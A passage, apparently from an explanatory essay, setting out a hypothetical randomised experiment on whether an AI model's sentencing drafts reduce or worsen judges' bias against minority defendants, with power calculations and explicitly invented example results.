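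Each file has two versions, one with a majority defendant and one with a minority defendant. In half the files only the name indicates ethnicity, and in the other half the file states it. The researchers recruit 180 judges, far fewer than took part in Pakistan, and randomly divide them into three groups of 60:

- Judges in the comparison group decide without the model.
- Judges in the draft group receive the model's draft along with the file.
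- Judges in the outline group write down a provisional decision before they see the draft, as in the Singapore pilots.

Every judge decides 20 files, ten in each version, and never sees both versions of the same file. The judges have as much time as on a normal working day. In the draft and outline groups, two of the drafts each judge receives cite a precedent that doesn't exist, to test how carefully the judge checks.

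The model also decides every file by itself, ten times in each version. Because model runs are cheap, the researchers can vary many more facts, such as the defendant's sex, wealth and dialect. They also rerun unchanged files to measure noise and add a meaningless remark to some files. To measure how easily the model is persuaded, they replace a strong defence submission with a weak one.

Each group of judges makes 1,200 decisions, 600 for each version. If different judges' sentences for the same file typically vary by about five months, counting acquittals as zero, the gap between the two versions has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 months in each group. The difference between two groups' gaps has a margin of about 0.8 months. The test could therefore detect an effect of a month or more, but not one of a week.

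Here are two invented sets of results, in extra months for the minority defendant:

| Who decides | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judges without the model | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Judges who see the draft at once | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Judges who decide provisionally first | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The model passes its own counterfactual test in both courts, and the judges in both courts have the same bias when they work alone. In the first court, the model's draft reduces the sentencing gap between majority and minority defendants by more than a month, because judges mostly follow it. In the second, the draft increases the gap by about as much, perhaps because judges correct harsh drafts more often for majority defendants. The researchers could check this by comparing how often judges shortened the proposed sentence in each version of the case.

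The first court would have a good reason to try the tool and to show judges the draft at once. The second should not use it in either form, although requiring judges to make a provisional decision before seeing the draft would prevent most of the harm. Judges may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, so if the first court adopts the tool, it should keep each draft with the final decision and regularly check which defendants' sentences the judges change.
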